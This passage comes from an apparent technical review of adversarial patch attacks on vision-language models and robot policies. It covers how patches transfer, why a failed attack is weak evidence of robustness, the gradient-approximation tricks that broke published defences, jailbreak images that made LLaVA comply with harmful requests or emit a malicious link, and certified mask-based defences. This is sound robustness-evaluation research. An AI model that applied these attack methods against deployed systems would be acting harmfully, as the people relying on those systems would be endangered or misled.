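Ordinary errors explain little of this transfer, since the baseline error rate in the companion study was low. But these tests also lacked a blank panel as a control, so they cannot show whether the patches transfer because they exploit features the models share or because any strange panel beside the road disrupts all three models. The second explanation is worth testing because the optimisation's gradient estimates were very rough, so it could hardly have fitted fine details of one model. Not fitting those details might itself help the patches transfer.

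### New models and new images

A universal patch may have to work on images from a different source as well as on a different model. It isn't clear which is harder. The universal patch by Liu and colleagues kept more of its effect on another model than on another dataset, but the infrared patch did the opposite.

Hu and colleagues made that patch using OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and images from the Infrared-COCO dataset. They counted a success whenever the encoder labeled a picture of a person as anything else. The patch succeeded on 94% of images from the same dataset and on 93% to 100% of images from four other datasets. It succeeded much less consistently on three other encoders.

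| Encoder | Patch made on OpenAI's CLIP | Patch made on the encoder itself |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 14.5% | 61.7% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 14.0% | 48.3% |

The average across models in the paper is 43.5%, but it includes OpenAI's CLIP itself. The average for the three other encoders is 26.5%.

Meta-CLIP has the same architecture as OpenAI's encoder, which may partly explain why the patch did best there. It can't be the whole explanation, because a patch made on Meta-CLIP succeeded only 9% of the time on OpenAI's CLIP. The transferred patch also did better on Meta-CLIP than the patch made for it, which succeeded 34.3% of the time. The search on Meta-CLIP must have missed more effective patterns, so the 34.3% figure understates how vulnerable that encoder is.

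Not every surrogate produces patches that transfer well between image collections. A patch made on OpenCLIP scored 61.7% on its own collection but between 15% and 26% on the others. OpenAI's CLIP may simply be easy to fool after being adapted to infrared images, whatever the images show.

Hu and colleagues also made a wearable version from cold packs under a jacket. In video from an infrared camera, it succeeded in 71% of frames indoors and 74% outdoors. They did not re-optimise it for these scenes.

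*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* reports that its universal attack transfers better between models than between datasets, but the difference is negligible. The attack repeats a small tile of faint noise across the whole image and also alters the prompt, so it isn't a patch in the sense used here. The paper measures success by the average similarity between the answers and "I am sorry". This similarity fell by 0.041 on average when the attack was moved to another dataset, and by 0.035 when it was moved to another model.

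There are also reasons to doubt the figures. Whenever a patch moved from one dataset to another, it lost exactly the same amount on classification, captioning and both kinds of question (0.045 in one case). Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree like this. The paper also gives two different models for the dataset test, LLaVA in the text and Flamingo in the table.

### An undemanding aim

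The successful attacks have much less specific goals than the computer-control patch by Aichberger and colleagues, which had to make the model produce an exact program. For example, the robot patch succeeds if the robot fails its task in any way, and PhysPatch succeeds if the model just mentions a stop sign.

No experiment fully isolates the effect of the aim. The robot tests come closest, because they include earlier patches designed to cause one chosen wrong action and others designed to cause any wrong action. With the LIBERO-Long surrogate, OpenVLA-oft-w completed 51.5% and 69.25% of its tasks under the patches for a chosen action, compared with 41.25% to 52.75% under the others. The researchers scored both kinds by how often the robot failed. But the patches for a chosen action were also weaker in the white-box test, so their aim may have made them less effective in general rather than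 harder to transfer.

Changing a model's driving decision may be no harder than changing its description of an object, if the decision follows from what the model sees. In a second test, Guo and colleagues asked the models whether the car should brake, accelerate, turn or go straight. They counted only answers in which the model acted because of the stop sign. PhysPatch succeeded in 37.4% of cases on GPT-4o, almost as often as when the model only had to describe the object. It also worked with other road signs, making GPT-4o report a speed limit sign in 35% of 100 photographs and a pedestrian crossing sign in 42%.

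### Recognisable content and text

Guo and colleagues noticed that feature-matching attacks produce patches that partly resemble the target, while patches from other attacks look more like random noise. If the target is a stop sign, this resemblance would help explain the transfer, since every driving model has to recognise stop signs. The paper shows examples but doesn't measure the resemblance, so the explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

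Recognisable content helps a patch transfer only if it serves the attacker's aim on the victim model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, one of the earlier methods produced patches that looked like the robot's gripper, and these transferred less well than the abstract patterns from UPA-RFAS. The researchers think the gripper pattern was tied too closely to the surrogate model and its training scenes.

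A sticker with a readable word is the limiting case because it needs no surrogate model and so can't overfit to one. The word can influence any model that reads it, and VLM developers deliberately train their models to read signs, documents and screens. Even on CLIP, adding text made Iablochnikov and Rogachev's ordinary cake sticker much more effective.

The letters still have to be large enough to stay legible after the image is resized, and the text has to change how the model describes the scene. A VLM can correctly report that a sticker on a wall has the words "stop sign" on it and still describe the road as clear.

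## Whether low success shows a robust model or a weak attack

The robot model π0 still completed most of its simulated tasks when attacked with the best patch optimised on OpenVLA-7B. Either π0 resists patches of that size, or patches optimised on OpenVLA-7B are badly suited to attacking it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* reports no patch optimised on π0 itself, so its results fit both explanations.

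### The argument from a low score

To infer from a low score that a model is robust, we need four things to be true:

1. The attack rarely succeeded.
2. If a working patch existed, the attack would have found it.
3. The criterion for success counts every outcome that would do harm.
4. The images, prompts, positions and random starts in the test represent the ones that matter in use.

Only the low success rate is a measurement. The other three are assumptions, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

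A success criterion can miss harm, as an experiment by Bailey and colleagues shows. To compare their images with a text attack, they added 32 optimised pieces of text to each instruction for LLaVA-13B. The model wrote exactly the target sentence, with its malicious link, in 13.5% of trials. But most of its answers contained the whole sentence followed by wrong words, and a user could have clicked the link in those answers too. The researchers required an exact match because a garbled address wouldn't work and odd text might make a user suspicious. This rule is sensible for measuring control over the output, but it understates how often the link would have reached the user.

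Representative trials can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can choose the conditions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* kept its patches away from objects, but a real attacker could choose the most damaging position. An attacker can also run the optimisation many times and keep the best patch. If one run in ten finds a working patch, a study that stops after five runs has a 59% chance of finding none.

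The assumption that the attack would have found a working patch is the hardest to defend. Suppose that an attack always fails on a robust model and succeeds on a vulnerable one with probability d. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is robust by

1 / (1 − d)

If d, the attack's chance of succeeding on a vulnerable model, is 0.9, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is robust by ten, but if d is 0.1, it multiplies them by only about 1.1. Researchers can estimate d by running the attack on models they know to be vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends a check of this kind for any new attack, using defences that others have already broken or models that the researchers have deliberately weakened.

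Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues give a rough estimate of d for transfer attacks. Every model they attacked directly was vulnerable, yet images made using one model almost never worked on another. The transfer attack therefore had a d close to zero as a test for vulnerability, so its failures give almost no evidence that a model is robust.

### Robustness as a claim about every allowed patch

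Let P be the set of allowed patches, for example all 50-pixel squares in any colours. Write s(p, x, T, l) = 1 if patch p succeeds at position l on image x with prompt T, and 0 if it fails. A universal patch has the success rate

R(p) = E over x, T, l of [ s(p, x, T, l) ]

and the model is robust to universal patches at level r if

R(p) ≤ r for every p in P

An attack produces one patch, p̂, and

R(p̂) ≤ max over p in P of R(p)

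The success rate of any attack is therefore a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, apart from sampling error. If p̂ fails in all of 100 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 3%. But this limit applies only to p̂, and other patches in P may work much better.

A universal patch gives an even weaker bound on what an attacker could do with a separate patch for each image. Suppose each of ten photographs has a patch that works on that photograph alone. No universal patch can then succeed on more than one photograph in ten, although every photograph is vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues define robustness image by image:

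E over x, y of [ max over allowed x′ of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer, x′ is an altered version of x, and L is the model's loss. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose the worst change for each image. Researchers usually can't compute that maximum, so they estimate it with attacks. They should also combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on 10% of the images, with no overlap, the model is vulnerable on at least 20%.

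Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack method can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

A failed attack can be good evidence of robustness if the attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues compare a strong attack with random testing. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An optimised attack searches for failures, so finding none is much stronger evidence than a million ordinary photographs handled correctly.

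### When more freedom gives a lower score

Some results are enough to show that the search for an attack was weak, without further experiments. If one set of allowed images contains another, the best attack in the larger set must be at least as good as the best in the smaller one. So if the attack scores lower with the larger set, the search must have missed a better attack.

This happened when Bailey and colleagues optimised images to make LLaVA-13B comply with harmful requests. They scored the answers to 100 test requests by hand.

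| What the attacker may change | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 4% |
| Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 10% |
| Every pixel, by up to 2/255 | 8% |
| Every pixel, by up to 4/255 | 76% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8/255 | 92% |
| Every pixel, by up to 16/255 | 92% |
| Every pixel, by up to 32/255 | 90% |
| Every pixel, to any colour | 64% |

An attacker who may use any colours may also use the image that scored 92% under the limit of 16/255. The best unconstrained image must therefore score at least 92% on these requests, but the search found one that scored only 64%. The model was the same, so the 28-point gap comes from the attack. The drops from 10% to 8% and from 92% to 90% are small enough to be chance.

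If the researchers had tested only unconstrained images, the model would have seemed to resist about a third of harmful requests even when the attacker controlled the whole image.

The likely cause is the loss, which rewarded replies that repeated a fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the request. An answer counted as a success only if the model then made a reasonable effort to do what was asked. After looking at the failures, Bailey and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had found an image that produced the exact opening without making the model answer, but they didn't test this. They also chose the final image by its results, graded by GPT-3.5, on only 25 other requests, so they may have picked a poor one.

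If an attack failed because of its loss function, a better optimiser wouldn't have helped. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such a loss inconsistent, because minimising it fully may still not produce a working attack. Researchers can check for this by reporting the loss alongside the success rate. When few attacks succeed, a low loss suggests that the attack optimised the wrong objective, while a high loss suggests that the optimisation stopped too early or got stuck.

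Bailey and colleagues ran no jailbreaks with patches, but the same check works for a patch made for one known photograph. A larger square can always have the same effect as a smaller one inside it, because the rest of the larger square can be filled with the photograph's original pixels. This doesn't work for a universal patch, because those pixels differ between photographs. If a universal patch gets weaker as it grows, that is therefore a reason to suspect that the search failed, but it doesn't prove it.

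*When Robots Obey the Patch* has an example of this. Larger patches did more damage on average, but on LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four sets of tasks, the robot completed 28% of its tasks when the patch covered 7% of the image and 41% when it covered 10%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues describe further checks for attacks on classifiers. Most of them also apply to patches.

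| Test | Result that points to a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Optimise the patch on the victim itself | Success rises sharply |
| Enlarge the patch until it covers the image | Success stays below 100% |
| Double the number of steps and add random starts | Success rises |
| Change the loss but keep the size and position | Success rises |
| Search without gradients | It beats the attack that uses gradients |

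After a transfer attack fails, the most informative test is to optimise a patch directly on the victim model. If that patch works, the model isn't robust, and the earlier patch failed because it didn't transfer. An attacker with the victim's weights can also use any patch made without them, so a strong attack on the victim should do at least as well as a transferred patch. When it does worse, as with the infrared patches tested on Meta-CLIP, the search on the victim was weak.

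Enlarging the patch tests whether the attack works at all. If the patch covers the whole image and the aim is to make the model report a dog, success is guaranteed, because the attacker can use a photograph of a dog. Success isn't guaranteed when the aim is to make the model output an exact sentence, but Bailey and colleagues achieved this with unconstrained images and with larger fixed squares, so a programming error probably doesn't explain why their 40-pixel square failed. A 40-pixel patch that works may still exist, since the optimisation may be harder at that size and have failed to find it.

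Rerunning an attack with more steps and more random starts shows whether the search had finished. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise success. The same check would show whether Bailey and colleagues' randomly placed 120-pixel patch failed because of the time limit.

A different loss can matter more than extra tuning. UPA-RFAS, the attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, did far more damage to OpenVLA-oft-w than patches made with earlier losses. The victim model was the same, and apparently so was the patch size, since the paper gives 50 by 50 pixels for all experiments. The model's apparent resistance to the earlier patches was therefore largely due to the weakness of those patches.

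Settings within UPA-RFAS had much smaller effects. In the tests on the four OpenVLA-oft models, task completion stayed between 58% and 62.75% across five limits on the noise added during optimisation, and between 61.5% and 63.75% across four weights for one part of the feature loss. But removing the feature loss removed nearly all of the transfer. Someone who tuned only the settings of an attack without that loss might have seen little improvement and wrongly concluded that the attack had reached its limit.

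An attack that searches without gradients has less information than one that uses them, so it should normally do worse. If it does better, the gradients are pointing the gradient-based attack in useless directions.

A model can pass all these tests and still be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers who treat five of the warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test, because some misleading gradients produce none of the five.

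### Defences that stronger attacks broke

Researchers have often mistaken a weak attack for a strong defence. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences for image classifiers from a single 2018 conference, all of which their designers claimed could withstand an attacker who had the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attacker's gradients were missing, wrong, random or too unstable to follow. Images that fooled the models still existed, but gradient descent couldn't find them.

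One common cause was a processing step g that cleaned the image before classification and had no usable gradient. Because g changed the image only slightly, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker could treat its gradient as that of a step that changes nothing:

1. Run the image through g and the classifier as usual, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss back to the output of g.
3. Apply that gradient directly to the original image, as if g weren't there.

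The resulting gradient is approximate, but over many steps it is good enough to find a working attack. Athalye and colleagues used this method and two related ones to break six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

The same trick could be useful against VLMs. Bailey and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence, but they didn't optimise their images to survive it. Compression usually changes an image only slightly, so an attacker could include it in the optimisation. Their results therefore don't show how well compression would work against an attacker who expected it.

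Two of the nine defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. The better one was adversarial training, in which developers train a model to classify attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a model trained this way still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for this defence. A strong evaluation can therefore support a claim of robustness, though usually a modest one.

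By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included attacks designed for the proposed defence. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas and published every result. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the others to zero. A tiny change to the image could then change which values were kept, so the output changed abruptly and the gradient became useless. The researchers often succeeded by simplifying the attack and using a loss that tracked success more closely.

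The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 defences against malicious text, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

These studies concern purpose-built defences, while most patch studies test ordinary VLMs. An ordinary VLM has no component designed to spoil gradients, so attacks are less likely to fail for that reason. But most of these models have also had no training to resist patches, so there is less reason to expect them to be robust.

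### Two readings of failed transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the "apparent robustness" of VLMs to transfer attacks, compared with language models and image classifiers. They suggest that VLMs may process images and text in a way that makes transfer harder. Their large, systematic effort supports this reading, because they should have found some transferable jailbreak images if standard methods could find them easily.

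They don't rule out that such images exist, however. Bailey and colleagues had earlier concluded that "shared weaknesses exist" because one of their images worked on two models. Luke Bailey and Scott Emmons co-wrote both papers, so the two don't represent opposing camps.

The ensemble results support the weak-attack explanation more strongly than the transfer failures alone suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues found images that worked on eight models at once, so for any one of the eight, there is an image that fools both it and the other seven. They couldn't find such an image without using that model's gradients. Transfer therefore failed because the attacker lacked information, not because the model had a general resistance to images that fool other models.

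Both readings can be right if they concern different questions. Low transfer scores are direct evidence about whether an attacker without access to the model can find a patch that works. They are little evidence about worst-case robustness, which depends on whether any allowed patch works.

The strength of that evidence depends on how well the test imitates a real attacker. A developer can learn more from a test that uses several kinds of attack, surrogates that an attacker would plausibly choose, and as much computing power as an attacker could obtain. If the attacker can send queries to the product, the test should include queries, since the universal patch in *Pandora's Box* needed only the model's answers.

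The evidence also goes out of date when a stronger attack appears. For example, a developer who had tested GPT-6 Astra only with AttackVLM's whole-image noise would have badly underestimated the risk from M-Attack.

A defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance also depends on keeping a secret. Carlini and colleagues accept some secrets in a defence, such as fresh random numbers for each input, but generally only if the defender can easily replace them and attackers can't extract them through queries. The weights of a closed VLM are hard to replace, because a developer can't quickly train a new model after a leak. If the product contains an unmodified public encoder, attackers can already get that part's weights.

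### Certified patch defences

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, while an attack gives an upper bound. The certificate proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer for a particular image. Suppose a defence has certificates for 60% of test images and the best known attack makes it fail on 25%. The true share of robust images then lies between 60% and 75%.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, provides such certificates for image classifiers. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one of them hides the patch completely wherever it is. On a 224-pixel image, 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide, are enough for any 32-pixel square patch, which covers 2% of the image. The defence then works as follows:

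1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked images.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they don't, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If all these doubly masked images keep the minority label, return it.
4. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The defender certifies an image by checking that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 classifications. If the image passes, no single patch of the permitted size can make the defence return a wrong label.

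The proof uses the mask that hides the patch. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label. A wrong label therefore can't be unanimous in step 2. A wrong minority label can't pass step 3 either, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label as a minority label. This label stays the same whichever second mask is added, so the defence returns it in step 3.

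The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights and the whole defence and has unlimited computing power, but it doesn't cover a larger patch or two separate patches. It applies to the classifier together with its masks, so the same classifier without them may still be vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover specific examples and don't guarantee anything about new ones. A defender can certify test photographs because their correct labels are known, which isn't the case for new pictures from the camera.

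The method also works for a VLM when the answer must come from a short list, such as "brake", "accelerate", "turn" or "go straight". The VLM then acts as a classifier, and the proof holds as long as it always gives the same answer to the same input. A driving system would need at least 36 model runs for each camera frame, and more whenever the answers disagreed.

Free-form text doesn't seem to have an equally strict guarantee. A VLM may describe 36 masked versions of a photograph in 36 different ways, even without a patch, so the answers would rarely be unanimous. The defender could group answers by meaning and treat each group as a label, but the certificate would then protect only the choice of group. The wording could still come from a run in which the patch was visible, so an answer that correctly mentions a pedestrian might also contain the attacker's link. To avoid this, the system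 would have to return only the group's name or a fixed sentence.

VLMs may tolerate the masks fairly well. In the HardPatch experiments, blacking out squares of the image changed the answers of three VLMs only slightly on average. But a single pair of masks that changes the label is enough to prevent a certificate. A mask that hides a small pedestrian would change the label even if the model described everything else correctly.
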